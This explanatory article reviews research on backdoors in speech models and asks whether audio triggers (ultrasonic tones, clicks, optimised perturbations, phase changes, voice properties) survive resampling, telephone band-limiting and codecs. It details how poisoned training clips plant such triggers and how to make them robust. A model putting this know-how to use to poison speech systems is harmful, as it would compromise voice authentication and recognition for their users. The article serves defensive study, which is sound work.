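# Do audio backdoor triggers survive codecs, resampling and speech preprocessing?

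## What is an audio backdoor trigger, and what happens to it on the way to the model?

An audio backdoor is behaviour that someone hides in a speech model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a particular sound or a property of the sound. The model works as its owner expects on all other input, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in models that recognise spoken commands, identify speakers, transcribe speech and label emotions. In most of these experiments, the model receives the triggered audio as an intact digital file. Deployed voice systems, however, filter, compress, trim and summarise audio between the microphone and the model, and any of these operations can weaken or delete the trigger.

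Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data. Developers of speech recognisers often crowdsource recordings, as *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2026) points out, so a malicious contributor can upload altered clips. In *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) add that the attacker could be the publisher of a dataset or ready-made model, or an employee of the company that builds the system. Some attacks assume more access, such as the one Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) study in *You Are the Trigger*, where the attacker can fine-tune the model (continue its training on new examples) but never alters the audio that the finished model receives.

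### Poisoning and its measures

Take a keyword recogniser, a small model that sorts one-second clips into ten command words. Its developer trains it on 10,000 clips. Someone has added a short click to 500 of them and labelled each of the 500 "stop", whatever the speaker actually said. Those 500 clips are poisoned recordings, and the poisoning rate, which *SpeechGuard* (2026) defines as poisoned clips divided by all clips, is 5%. Training pushes the model towards anything that predicts the labels. In the poisoned clips the click predicts "stop" perfectly, so the model picks up a rule about clicks alongside its knowledge of the ten words. (A harder variant, clean-label poisoning, leaves the labels correct.)

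Two measures describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on clips without the trigger; for transcription, the word error rate takes its place. The attack success rate is the share of triggered clips that produce the attacker's output, and evaluators normally leave out clips whose true label is already the attacker's choice:

attack success rate = triggered clips answered "stop" ÷ triggered clips in which the speaker said something else

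Suppose the test set holds 1,000 clips, 100 for each word, and the model gets 950 right. Clean accuracy is 95%. The tester now adds the click to the 900 clips that do not say "stop", and the model answers "stop" to 882 of them, an attack success rate of 98%. Finally the tester compresses the same 900 clicked clips and the count falls to 441, or 49%. Survival, the part of the attack success rate that remains after a processing step, is then 49 ÷ 98, or one half. (All these figures are invented.)

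In *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that joins a speech encoder to a text model and answers questions about a recording. They mixed a 220-millisecond typewriter click into about 5% of the training recordings and relabelled the speakers in those recordings as female. The click then produced the answer "female" in 94.41% of eligible test cases, while accuracy on clean recordings fell from 98.12% to 94.03%. In transcription, neither one click nor three in a row had any effect, but clicks repeated through the whole recording made the model write the attacker's sentence 99.20% of the time. The difference probably affects whether a trigger survives preprocessing, since one cut can remove a single click but not a series spread through the recording. This is an inference, as Fortier and colleagues did not trim their audio.

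In their emotion task, the model gave the label "angry" to 13.78% of the clips in which the actor was not portraying anger, even before any poisoning. An attack success rate of 15% or 20% on that task would therefore be poor evidence of a working backdoor. After processing, a tester also needs to measure the rate of false activations, which is how often clean clips that went through the same step produce the attacker's output.

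### What the software sees of a sound

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of numbers that trace air pressure over time. The sampling rate is how many of these numbers there are per second, and many speech models work at 16,000. Sampled audio can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, a limit called the Nyquist frequency, so audio sampled 16,000 times per second holds nothing above 8,000 Hz.

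The same sound also has a spectrum, which describes it as a sum of pure tones. Each tone has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where it is in its cycle). Delaying some frequencies slightly relative to others changes the phases but not the magnitudes, and people barely notice. Because speech changes quickly, software usually computes the spectrum over short overlapping frames, commonly about 25 milliseconds long, with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds. A 220-millisecond click touches about twenty frames. It appears as a sudden spike in the waveform, and its energy spreads over many frequencies in the spectrum.

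### The front end, in order

The front end is all the processing between the captured sound and the first layer of the model. A common order runs as follows.

1. Capture: a microphone and a converter turn air pressure into samples at a fixed rate.
2. Gain control evens out loudness, so that quiet and loud talkers reach the model at a similar level, and noise suppression lowers the parts of the signal judged not to be speech.
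3. A codec compresses the audio to save storage or bandwidth; a lossy codec, such as MP3, Opus or a telephone codec, does this by discarding information.
4. Decoding turns the compressed data back into a waveform.
5. Resampling converts that waveform to the sampling rate on which the model was trained.
6. Voice-activity detection (VAD) marks which stretches contain speech, so that the system can drop the rest.
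7. Feature extraction condenses each frame into log-mel features, the logarithm of sound energy in overlapping frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch.

Real systems omit some steps and reorder others. A keyword spotter that runs inside a loudspeaker may have no codec. An uploaded podcast has been through a codec, perhaps twice, but may not go through a noise suppressor. Some calling software runs VAD before the codec to avoid transmitting silence, and some services clean the audio on the server after decoding. Some models, such as the speaker recogniser RawNet3, take the waveform directly and skip the feature step. The signal processing alone implies that the order affects a trigger, because a VAD receives the click at full strength if it runs before the noise suppressor, but only what the suppressor left if it runs after.

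Noise suppressors and other speech enhancers are now often trained models, so they can contain backdoors too. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes an enhancer backdoor triggered by unusually clean speech. The enhancer still improves noisy speech, but it can turn clean speech into silence, so the recogniser that receives its output could fail even without a backdoor of its own.

Even the first step changes the trigger. When an attacker plays triggered speech T(x) from a loudspeaker, the microphone receives

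T′(x) = h ∗ T(x) + n

where h is the room's impulse response (the pattern of echoes that the room adds to any sound), the asterisk stands for convolution, the operation that lays those echoes over the signal, and n is background noise. Chen and colleagues argue that this distortion breaks the link between the trigger and the backdoor, and that digital attacks therefore fail in real rooms. Later measurements are kinder to the attacker. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, played 200 triggered utterances per model from a smartphone to a computer one metre away. The attack success rate went from 100% to 96.5% on one speaker recogniser and from 98.5% to 99% on another, a difference of one clip. On RawNet3 it dropped from 96% to 78%. These are measurements on a backdoor trigger, though from one short distance in one ordinary room.

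### Five families of trigger

*STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts triggers into added patterns, transformations of the whole signal, and changes to its meaningful content, while *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) separates perturbations from components of speech such as pitch and timbre. For judging survival, it is more useful to group triggers by where they sit in the signal, because a processing step keeps or discards particular parts of it. This grouping gives five families.

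The simplest triggers are tones above the speech band. Koffas and Conti (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, poisoned less than 1% of the training data with an inaudible ultrasonic tone and reached an attack success rate of 100%. They also triggered an Android application by playing the tone over the air. But *FlowMur* (2023) notes that low-pass filters, which are common in speech recognition systems, easily remove ultrasound.

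Some triggers are short added sounds, such as clicks, car horns, birdsong and footsteps. They are audible but can pass for background noise. Each occupies a specific part of the recording, which may or may not overlap with speech. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) varied how loud such sounds were relative to the speech, and trained one model to respond to several of them, each tied to a different speaker.

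To make a faint optimised perturbation, the attacker searches computationally for a quiet pattern that models respond to strongly. FlowMur runs this search on a substitute model because its attacker has limited knowledge of the real one. An attacker can also simulate room echo and noise during the search so that the pattern still works despite them. How well such a trigger survives a codec or a suppressor presumably depends on whether the search accounted for that processing.

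Phase or delay changes leave the strength of each frequency almost unchanged. Xiong and colleagues pass speech through a filter that delays frequencies by different amounts. They control the group delay, τ(ω) = −dφ/dω, which is the negative of the rate at which the filter's phase φ changes with frequency ω. The attack success rate averaged 97.00% across two datasets and three speaker recognisers. To check that phase carried the trigger, they separated the spectrum's phase from its magnitude. The model named the attacker's chosen speaker for 99.8% of clips when they kept only the altered phase, compared with 0.3% when they kept only the magnitude, which is about the same as for clean speech.

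Other triggers are properties of the speech itself, such as who is talking, the echo of the room, the speed, the emotion, or a slow change of loudness. Krčo and colleagues used one actor's natural voice as the trigger, so nobody has to add anything to the audio when the model is in use. Chen and colleagues used the echo of a particular room and report attack success rates above 92% for command recognition and 97% for speaker recognition, at distances over five metres. In *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary loudness or frequency in a regular pattern and report high success both digitally and over the air. Xiong and colleagues reran the loudness version and got attack success rates from 61% to 98%, depending on the model and the data.

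Triggers in this last family are hard to remove without damaging the speech, but they are also hard to keep from firing on unintended clips. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that natural variation in emotion can set off an emotional trigger by accident. Krčo and colleagues found that, for one target speaker, the backdoor fired on 10.9% of clips from the most similar other voices.

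### Matched and mismatched processing

A processing step, such as a codec that might blur the click in the keyword example, can act on the training audio, the audio the model receives in use, both or neither.

| Training audio | Audio at use | The click in training | The click at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Unprocessed | Sharp | Sharp |
| Processed | Processed | Blurred | Blurred |
| Processed | Unprocessed | Blurred | Sharp |
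| Unprocessed | Processed | Sharp | Blurred |

Headline attack success rates generally come from experiments that apply no processing on either side, or the same basic preparation on both. Attackers seldom get to choose the processing. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, for instance, the attacker knows nothing about how the target system preprocesses its audio.

If the codec deletes the click, the attack fails in every row except the unprocessed one, because the model either gets 500 wrong labels with no click to learn from, or learns the click and never receives it at use. If the codec only changes the click's shape, the results can differ between rows. A model trained on blurred clicks may respond to blurred clicks, while a model trained on sharp ones does not recognise them. So when a tester processes only the audio at use and the attack success rate falls, the step may have removed the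 trigger or left a usable trigger in an unfamiliar form. Processing the training audio as well distinguishes the two. Because a mismatch between training audio and audio at use can also make the attack fail, a defender who sees a step defeat a backdoor cannot assume that it would defeat one trained on audio that had gone through the same pipeline.

Xiong and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of what happens when a trigger is simply unfamiliar to the model. They trained a model on a delay trigger centred at 4,000 Hz, then moved the centre by 500 Hz at inference. The attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 0.9% in one direction and 1.5% in the other. When they trained new models on triggers centred at other frequencies and tested each with its own trigger, the rate stayed high over a broad range, so the moved trigger failed only because the model had not learned it. The experiment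 changed the trigger rather than the front end, so it does not show that any codec or resampler causes this kind of mismatch.

The effect of a mismatch between training and use can also depend on its direction. With the centre frequency held at its trained value, reducing the total delay to 40% of its trained amount lowered the attack success rate to 16.6%, but increasing the delay to 140% gave a rate of 99.9%. A front-end step that weakens the trigger only at use could therefore harm the attack far more than the same step applied only in training, where the model learns a weak trigger and later receives a strong one. Applying this result to front ends is also an inference.

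Krčo and colleagues processed audio only at use, not during fine-tuning. Restricting the actor's speech to the telephone band, 300 to 3,400 Hz, cut the mean attack success rate from 90.2% to 53.2%, a survival of 0.59. They suggest that some of the voice cues lie outside that band. The mismatch between fine-tuning and test audio would explain the fall equally well, and telling the two explanations apart would require a model fine-tuned on telephone-band speech. The average is also uncertain. The standard deviation over three training runs was 49 points, so the best and worst runs were more than 80 points apart, with the backdoor nearly intact in at least one run and nearly gone in at least one other.

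Mismatched processing can also degrade the model's accuracy, which makes the attack success rate hard to interpret. When Xiong and colleagues resampled test audio to 8,000 samples per second, one speaker recogniser's clean accuracy fell from 98.89% to 10.32%, while the attack success rate stayed at 91.81%. They do not report how often clean clips resampled in the same way were also identified as the attacker's chosen speaker, so it is unclear how much of the 91.81% was due to the trigger and how much to the model's failure to tell speakers apart.

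## What do resampling and band-limiting remove?

Resampling to a lower rate removes everything above the new Nyquist frequency. A trigger that lies entirely above that limit, such as an ultrasonic tone, is predictably removed unless the converter is faulty. Band-limiting, as on a telephone line, removes a range of frequencies whether or not the sampling rate changes. Its effect on a trigger that runs through the whole voice is much harder to predict.

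### What happens to a 21 kHz tone

Take a tone at 21 kHz (21,000 cycles per second) in a recording with a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz. The Nyquist frequency is 22.05 kHz, so the recording can hold the tone. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, however, the tone completes 21 ÷ 16 = 1.3125 cycles between one sample and the next. Each sample captures only where the tone is in its cycle at that instant, so the extra whole cycle leaves no trace. The numbers are the same as for a tone that advances 0.3125 of a cycle each time, which is a 5 kHz tone. For every sample number n,

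cos(2π · 21n/16) = cos(2π · 5n/16 + 2πn) = cos(2π · 5n/16)

A correct resampler avoids this by using a low-pass filter to remove frequencies above the new limit before it reduces the number of samples. The filter removes the 21 kHz tone, so the model receives practically the clean clip. Without the filter, the tone folds down to 5 kHz, where it reaches the model and a person could hear it too.

In general, a tone at frequency f folds to |f − k·fs|, where fs is the new sampling rate and k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. For the 21 kHz tone this gives:

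| Sampling rate | Nyquist frequency | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.1 kHz | 22.05 kHz | 21 kHz tone | 21 kHz tone |
| 40 kHz | 20 kHz | Nothing | 19 kHz tone |
| 16 kHz | 8 kHz | Nothing | 5 kHz tone |
| 8 kHz | 4 kHz | Nothing | 3 kHz tone |

Folding can also happen at the microphone, if the converter samples at 16 kHz with no filter in front of it, or when software writes a 21 kHz sine wave straight into a 16 kHz file. A good resampler doesn't prevent the second case, because the program computes the samples directly, without resampling.

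Real converters do not always match either column. One that interpolates linearly between the 44.1 kHz samples would, by calculation, leave the 5 kHz copy at about 44% of the original amplitude and add another copy at 7.1 kHz, at about 37%. Even good filters cut off gradually, so a trigger just above the limit, such as one at 8.2 kHz, might come through weakened and folded to 7.8 kHz. A 21 kHz tone is so far above 8 kHz that any reasonable filter removes it.

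Faulty resampling only at inference would probably break the attack, because a model that learned the trigger at 21 kHz was not trained on a 5 kHz tone paired with the attacker's label. The same fault in both training and inference would leave an audible trigger that the model could learn easily. These conclusions come from the mathematics of sampling, not from experiments on backdoored models.

### Putting ultrasound into 16 kHz speech

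Koffas and Conti used a 21 kHz tone for their ultrasonic attack. Their speech data came from Speech Commands, a public collection of short, single-word recordings sampled at 16 kHz. Audio sampled at that rate can only represent frequencies up to 8 kHz, so they upsampled the whole dataset to 44.1 kHz.

They then trained two convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in the features, and an LSTM, which processes the features in sequence. They poisoned at most 80 recordings when comparing tones of different lengths and positions on the convolutional networks, or 0.59% of the training data in the ten-word version of the dataset and 0.21% in the 30-word version. Long tones gave a high attack success rate with as few as 20 poisoned recordings. A tone of only 20 milliseconds in the middle of the clip needed about 200 for a rate close to 100%. The LSTM was harder to attack. On ten words,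 the smaller convolutional network had a clean accuracy of 90.13% without poisoning and 90.14% with 80 poisoned recordings, so the owner would not have noticed the attack from clean accuracy.

Koffas and Conti acknowledge that their attack will not work if the speech recogniser uses a sampling rate below 40 kHz, and that a low-pass filter could also defeat it. (The exact limit for a 21 kHz tone is 42 kHz, which they give in their description of the attacker.) They tested neither a lower rate nor a filter, so both claims are inferences from signal processing, though strong ones. After a correct conversion to 16 kHz, a clip with the tone is practically identical to the same clip without it, so almost none of the trigger reaches the model.

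The start of the tone is a small exception. Koffas and Conti noticed a slight click there when they played a poisoned clip at high volume. Any abrupt onset spreads a little energy over all frequencies, and a low-pass filter would let the part below 8 kHz through. Their experiments do not show whether a model could learn from what remains.

The upsampling also affects how to interpret the results near 100%. After a good conversion to 44.1 kHz, a 16 kHz clip contains essentially nothing above 8 kHz, so the tone was essentially the only signal in that range. Because it also appeared only in poisoned recordings, it should be very easy for a model to learn. Speech recorded at 44.1 kHz would have consonants and background noise above 8 kHz, though probably little energy close to 21 kHz.

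The attack also works only if the developer trains on audio with a high sampling rate. If an attacker contributes clips to a 16 kHz collection, resampling removes the tone before training begins. Koffas and Conti concede that at rates below 42 kHz the attacker would have to modify the entire training set. They note that popular speech-to-text services accept higher rates, but a service that accepts a 44.1 kHz file may still convert it to 16 kHz before the model receives it.

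Over the air, the backdoor fired on the Android phone only in silence, because the tone was too quiet to stand out from speech. The attack success rate stayed above 80% at distances up to one metre with home cinema speakers, but with a laptop it was high only when the phone was right next to the laptop.

### The unexplained ultrasonic baseline

Later results in a 2026 paper on modulation triggers by Cai and colleagues appear to contradict this. The paper compares its new attacks with several older ones, including an ultrasonic trigger. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the ultrasonic trigger reached attack success rates of 93.21% to 97.70% across four speaker recognisers and two datasets, LibriSpeech (audiobook readings) and VoxCeleb1 (celebrity interviews). Both datasets come as recordings sampled at 16 kHz, which cannot contain ultrasound.

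The paper includes a symbol for the sampling rate in one formula but gives no value, and it mentions neither the frequency of the ultrasonic trigger nor any resampling. Its scores rule out the combination of a steady ultrasonic tone as the trigger and a correct conversion of the data to 16 kHz. That conversion would have removed the tone from both the training and test clips, and the attack success rate would have been very low.

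Cai and colleagues may have upsampled the data, as Koffas and Conti did. An earlier paper with the same lead author, *PBSM* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), ran an ultrasonic baseline on Speech Commands at a sampling rate of 40 kHz, "below which the baseline would fail". It also does not give the pulse's frequency. If the pulse was at the original 21 kHz, a 40 kHz sampling rate was slightly too low, and the tone would have folded to 19 kHz, where most adults could not hear it but a model could still learn it.

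Alternatively, the software may have written an ultrasonic sine wave directly into 16 kHz clips. A 21 kHz wave would then have become a 5 kHz tone. High attack success rates would be unsurprising, but the trigger would be audible and not ultrasonic.

Upsampling seems the better guess, since the lead author already knew in 2022 that the baseline needed it, but this is uncertain because 16 kHz is a normal rate for these datasets. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023) report using 16 kHz audio in *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack*, which attacked two of the same recognisers on the same two datasets. If Cai and colleagues upsampled only for the ultrasonic attack, they would have compared attacks on differently prepared data.

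Results for re-implemented attacks can also differ widely between papers. PhaseBack, a phase trigger, had an attack success rate of 98.71% on the ECAPA-TDNN recogniser with VoxCeleb1 when Ye and colleagues ran it, but 63.21% in the modulation paper. Ye and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data, compared with 5% in the modulation paper, which may explain some of the gap.

The sampling rate in the modulation paper's public code should settle the question. Until that rate is known, the ultrasonic figures are not evidence that ultrasound survives in a 16 kHz system. This doubt does not apply to the paper's own triggers, which vary the loudness or frequency of speech over a few slow cycles and do not depend on content above 8 kHz.

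There is one way for ultrasound to reach a 16 kHz model. In *BackDoor* (2017), which despite its name is about microphones and not about poisoned models, Roy, Hassanieh and Roy Choudhury exploit the fact that a microphone's diaphragm and amplifier distort sound slightly. Suppose the distortion adds a small amount of the square of the incoming signal. Two tones at 40 and 45 kHz then get multiplied together, and

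2 cos(a) cos(b) = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b)

so the product includes a tone at their difference, 5 kHz. This audible-range copy arises inside the microphone, before the filter that precedes sampling, and a later conversion to 16 kHz would keep it. Roy and his co-authors used the effect to send data to unmodified microphones. Koffas and Conti deliberately did not use it. That it could carry a backdoor trigger into a 16 kHz system is therefore an inference, and the model would have to know the trigger as an ordinary 5 kHz tone.

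### What a telephone band takes from a voice

Filters are much less effective against a trigger that changes the whole voice. Cai and colleagues (2022) raise the pitch of the entire recording and hide a short, loud signal in it. They argue that such a trigger is not limited by the sampling rate because it transforms all of the speech. In the follow-up *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add that filtering may remove the short signal but cannot restore the original pitch.

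A trigger that raises a voice's pitch can remain in the audio after telephone band-limiting. Raising a voice by n semitones multiplies its frequencies by 2^(n/12), so five semitones take a voice with a pitch of 120 Hz to about 160 Hz. A telephone band that starts at 300 Hz removes both of those frequencies. But the raised voice also has overtones at multiples of its pitch, at about 320, 480, 640 Hz and so on, and their spacing still reveals the raised pitch. The model may not respond to the trigger even when it is still in the audio.

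Limiting audio to the telephone band (300 to 3,400 Hz) can substantially weaken a backdoor attack, even when the trigger is natural speech. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-medium, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, to write a fixed phrase whenever one particular actor speaks, and tested it on 190 recordings of the actor held out of training. Limiting the recordings to the telephone band lowered the average attack success rate from 90.2% to 53.2%, while moderate background noise and moderate echo lowered it only to 81.4% and 83.5%.

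The three training runs must have scored about 2% or lower, around 60%, and above 96%, because scores can only fall between 0% and 100% and these averaged 53.2% with a standard deviation of 49.0 points. Any test plan has to allow for this much variation between runs. After filtering, the false activation rate on 80 clips of other speakers was 0%, down from 1.7%, so the filter did not make the models fire at random. Krčo and colleagues ran this test only for the actor for whom the backdoor worked best. For four other actors, the average attack success rate on Whisper-medium was between 49.9% and 67.7% even without filtering.

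Band-limiting can weaken a trigger made of ordinary speech even when the words remain intelligible, because recognising a speaker need not depend on the same parts of the sound as recognising words. The telephone band covers only 3.1 of the 8 kHz that Whisper can receive. The basic pitch of most adult voices lies below it. Much of the hiss in sounds like "s" lies above it, as do the higher resonances of the throat and mouth, which vary from person to person. Fine-tuning rewards any cue, at any frequency, that separates the actor from the other speakers in the training data. If one run depended on cues inside the telephone band and another on cues outside it, the three models would differ in roughly the way they did. This explanation is an inference from acoustics.

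Voice anonymisation experiments by Krčo and colleagues give some indirect support. One method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its individual character but preserves the speaker's rhythm, pacing and intonation. It reduced the attack success rate on Whisper-medium from at least 50% on unaltered clips to 7.3% for one actor and 3.4% for another. The models seem to have relied more on the voice's frequency content, which a filter also changes, than on the manner of speaking.

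Much of that loss came from the mismatch between the audio the model was trained on and the audio it was used on. When Krčo and colleagues included anonymised clips in the fine-tuning data, the rates on anonymised speech rose to 74.0% and 99.1%, so anonymisation had left enough of each voice for a model to learn. The same might be true of telephone speech.

### Why upsampling restores nothing

Traditional telephone audio is sampled at 8 kHz, so a system has to upsample it before a model like Whisper can use it. Upsampling increases each second of audio from 8,000 samples to 16,000, but the resampler calculates all of the new samples from the old ones. If two recordings differ only in that one contains a trigger at 6 kHz, a correct conversion to 8 kHz makes them identical because it removes everything above 4 kHz. Any upsampler must then produce the same output for both, so no later step can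 tell which one had the trigger.

Some upsamplers add energy to the empty upper range. A crude one that repeats every sample creates mirror images, so a 3 kHz component of the voice gains a copy at 5 kHz. Some trained models fill in the missing frequencies with what usually accompanies the lower ones. Neither method can recover the 6 kHz trigger, because nothing in its input depends on the trigger. At most, they could produce something similar by chance, and they would do so for the clean recording too.

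You therefore can't tell from a file's sampling rate which frequencies the audio actually contains. A 16 kHz recording may hold telephone speech with nothing above 4 kHz, just as the 44.1 kHz clips in the ultrasonic experiment held speech with nothing above 8 kHz. A tester has to look at the spectrum to find out whether a high-frequency trigger could still be present. A defender can remove any trigger that lies wholly above 4 kHz by converting the audio to an 8 kHz sampling rate and back, if the converter filters properly, but this also removes part of the speech.

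Krčo and colleagues describe their telephone condition only as a frequency limit. A real call would also pass through a codec, which alters the speech inside the band.

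## Which triggers survive MP3, Opus and telephone codecs?

Triggers that are loud, lie in the speech band and resemble speech will probably survive most lossy codecs. Triggers too faint for people to hear may disappear at low bit rates, because many codecs discard inaudible detail first. Both statements are mostly inferences from how codecs work. Very few published tests send a backdoor trigger through a codec, and in the clearest, a phone-call experiment from 2023, the codec is not named. Researchers have done many more measurements with adversarial audio, which is sound altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with.

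### How MP3 rounds away a faint tone

MP3 is a perceptual codec, meaning that it discards parts of the audio based on a model of human hearing. The encoder processes the audio in short blocks, with four steps for each.

1. It transforms the waveform into 576 values, one for each narrow slice of the spectrum. At a sampling rate of 44.1 kHz, a slice is about 38 Hz wide.
2. It estimates how strong a sound would have to be in each region for a listener to notice it. A loud sound masks weaker sounds close to it in frequency, so this threshold rises around the loud parts of speech.
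3. It rounds every value to a multiple of a step size, with large steps where the listener would not notice the error and small steps elsewhere.
4. It packs the rounded values without further loss and gives the commonest ones, such as zero, the shortest codes.

The bit rate, in kilobits per second (kbps), limits how many bits the encoder can use. A low bit rate forces it to quantize in larger steps.

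Suppose that some speech has a component of strength 1,000 at 1,000 Hz, and an attacker has hidden a tone of strength 11 at 1,150 Hz. The tone is about 39 decibels weaker, and few listeners could hear it beside the speech. With a step size of Δ, the decoder produces

decoded value = Δ × round(value ÷ Δ)

| | Speech component | Hidden tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 11 |
| Low bit rate, step of 60 | 17 steps, decoded as 1,020 | 0 steps, decoded as 0 |
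| High bit rate, step of 4 | 250 steps, decoded as 1,000 | 3 steps, decoded as 12 |

(The numbers are invented, and MP3's real steps also grow with the size of the value.) The low bit rate removes the tone, and no later processing can restore it. The high bit rate keeps the tone, but its finer steps require almost four more bits for the speech component alone.

The cut-off is half a step, so with a step of 60, a tone of strength 29 vanishes and one of strength 31 comes back as 60. A tone that shares a slice with speech is less predictable. Adding 11 to 1,000 makes no difference, because both 1,000 and 1,011 round to 1,020, but adding 11 to 985 raises the rounded value from 960 to 1,020. A long, faint tone could therefore leave scattered traces in the blocks where it changes the rounded value.

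Perceptual codecs save bits on sounds that listeners cannot hear, so an attacker who hides a trigger in those sounds risks losing it in compression. Phase and delay triggers partly avoid this problem. They are hard to hear, but they change the timing of loud speech components instead of adding quiet sound, so the encoder cannot round them to zero without also losing audible speech.

### Opus changes its method with the bit rate

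Many voice systems receive audio that has been through Opus. Messaging apps convert voice notes to Opus, internet calls use Opus or G.711, and streaming services convert uploads to MP3 or its successor AAC (Roh, Monteuuis et al., *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, 2026).

Opus, specified in RFC 6716, combines two coding methods. SILK, the one for speech, predicts each sample from earlier ones with a filter that models the throat and mouth, then uses the voice's current pitch to predict how the sound will repeat. The encoder sends the settings for both predictions and a rounded version of the remainder, which is the part of the signal they missed. Speech is fairly predictable, so its remainder is small. A sudden click is unpredictable, so almost all of it ends up in the remainder, where it and the speech share a limited number of bits.

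The transform mode, CELT, splits the audio into frequencies as MP3 does, but it stores each band's energy separately from its detail. If the encoder runs out of bits for a band, the decoder fills it with noise or a copy of lower frequencies, scaled to the stored energy. A tone in such a band would lose its shape, but some of its energy would remain. In the hybrid mode, SILK codes everything up to 8 kHz and CELT codes the rest.

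Opus also limits the range of frequencies, and encoders usually choose a narrower range at lower bit rates:

| Opus bandwidth | Highest frequency | Available modes |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowband | 4 kHz | Speech, transform |
| Mediumband | 6 kHz | Speech |
| Wideband | 8 kHz | Speech, transform |
| Super-wideband | 12 kHz | Hybrid, transform |
| Fullband | 20 kHz | Hybrid, transform |

Even in fullband mode, Opus doesn't encode frequencies as high as 21 kHz, so at any bit rate it should remove the 21 kHz tone that Koffas and colleagues used as a trigger. A 6 kHz trigger could survive one call but not the next if the connection worsens and the encoder switches to narrowband.

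### What telephone codecs keep

G.711, the classic codec of landline telephony, has no model of hearing at all. It takes 8,000 samples per second and stores each one in 8 bits, which makes 64 kbps. Before rounding, it stretches quiet samples and squeezes loud ones. The version used in North America and Japan follows the mu-law formula

F(x) = sgn(x) · ln(1 + μ|x|) ÷ ln(1 + μ), with μ = 255

where x is the sample on a scale from −1 to 1 and sgn(x) is its sign. A sample at 1% of full volume gets F = 0.23, so nearly a quarter of the codes on each side of zero go to the quietest 1% of the range. The decoder reverses the formula.

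G.711's rounding error scales with the signal, so it amounts to noise roughly 38 decibels below the speech. The hidden tone in the MP3 example was about as weak, at 39 decibels below the speech, but it occupies a single frequency while the noise spreads over 4,000 Hz. In a 38 Hz slice around the tone, the tone would still be nearly 20 decibels stronger than the noise. G.711 would therefore probably keep a faint tone that MP3 discards at a low bit rate, as long as the tone lies inside the telephone band.

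AMR, a common codec for mobile calls, instead sends settings for a model of the voice, which the receiving phone uses to recreate the sound. For every 20 milliseconds, the encoder describes the shape of the throat and mouth as a filter, the pitch as a repetition of recent sound, and the remainder as a few pulses from a fixed list. It runs many combinations through the model and keeps the one whose output is closest to the original, weighting errors by how audible they are. At its highest rate, 12.2 kbps, AMR uses 244 bits for those 20 milliseconds, compared with 1,280 for G.711. Its lowest rate is 4.75 kbps.

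The wideband successor, AMR-WB, covers 50 to 7,000 Hz at rates from 6.6 to 23.85 kbps. But its decoder generates everything above 6,400 Hz from shaped noise, so a tone at 6,700 Hz is lost even though it lies within the nominal range.

AMR encodes sound with a model built for voices, so it can represent a changed pitch or a different speaker, but it has no spare parameters for encoding a faint perturbation. Birdsong and car horns fall in between, because the codec can only approximate them with that model.

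### Neural codecs and their tokens

Neural codecs replace the hand-written rules with trained networks. An encoder network turns the sound into lists of numbers, a quantiser replaces these with entries from learned tables, and a decoder network rebuilds a waveform from the entry numbers, or tokens. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, explain the usual quantiser, which uses several tables (codebooks) in turn. Each codebook describes what the previous ones left over:

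qₖ = the entry in codebook k nearest to rₖ, and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

where r₁ is the encoder's output. The decoder receives the sum of all the chosen entries.

Suppose a trigger raises a number from 7.3 to 7.45, and a codec's first codebook contains multiples of 5, the second whole numbers, and the third multiples of 0.25. The first two produce 5 + 2 = 7 in both cases, so a codec with only those two sends identical tokens with and without the trigger. The third adds 0.25 to the clean version and 0.5 to the triggered one, so the tokens differ. Using more codebooks raises both the bit rate and the trigger's chance of surviving. Real codecs do this with long lists of numbers.

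The decoder network has also learned what recordings normally sound like, so when the tokens represent an unusual sound poorly, its output may be closer to ordinary speech than to the trigger. This is also an inference.

### What each family of trigger should lose

The codecs' designs lead to different predictions for the five families of trigger. None of the entries below is a measurement.

| Trigger | MP3 or Opus at a low bit rate | G.711 | AMR |
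|---|---|---|---|
| Tone at 21 kHz | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Loud click or horn | Mostly kept, possibly smeared | Kept within the telephone band | Distorted |
| Faint optimised perturbation | Largely lost | Partly kept within the telephone band | Largely lost |
| Phase or delay change | Kept where speech is strong, lost where the decoder fills in noise | Kept within the telephone band | Hard to predict |
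| Pitch, speed or loudness of the voice | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |

"Kept" refers only to the audio, not to whether the model still responds.

### The phone-call test of a backdoor

*MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacks speaker verification, which checks whether callers are who they claim to be. The trigger is about three seconds of synthetic speech in a voice close to the average of many speakers, so a poisoned model accepts it as almost any customer. An attempt counted as successful if the model's similarity score for the trigger and the customer's voice exceeded 0.75.

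For the telephone test, the researchers called another phone, played the trigger towards the calling phone's microphone, and gave the six poisoned models the sound that arrived at the other end. They ran the test with two versions of the poisoned recordings, one containing the original trigger and the other a simulated telephone version. The simulation added noise, applied a filter from 300 to 3,400 Hz and rounded the samples more coarsely, but didn't use an actual codec.

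The attack was notably weaker over the phone when the training data contained the original trigger. Guo and colleagues report that using the simulated version instead left little difference between the phone and a digital file, with an attack success rate of 80% across the six models. However, in the next paragraph of their paper they give an average of over 60%, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

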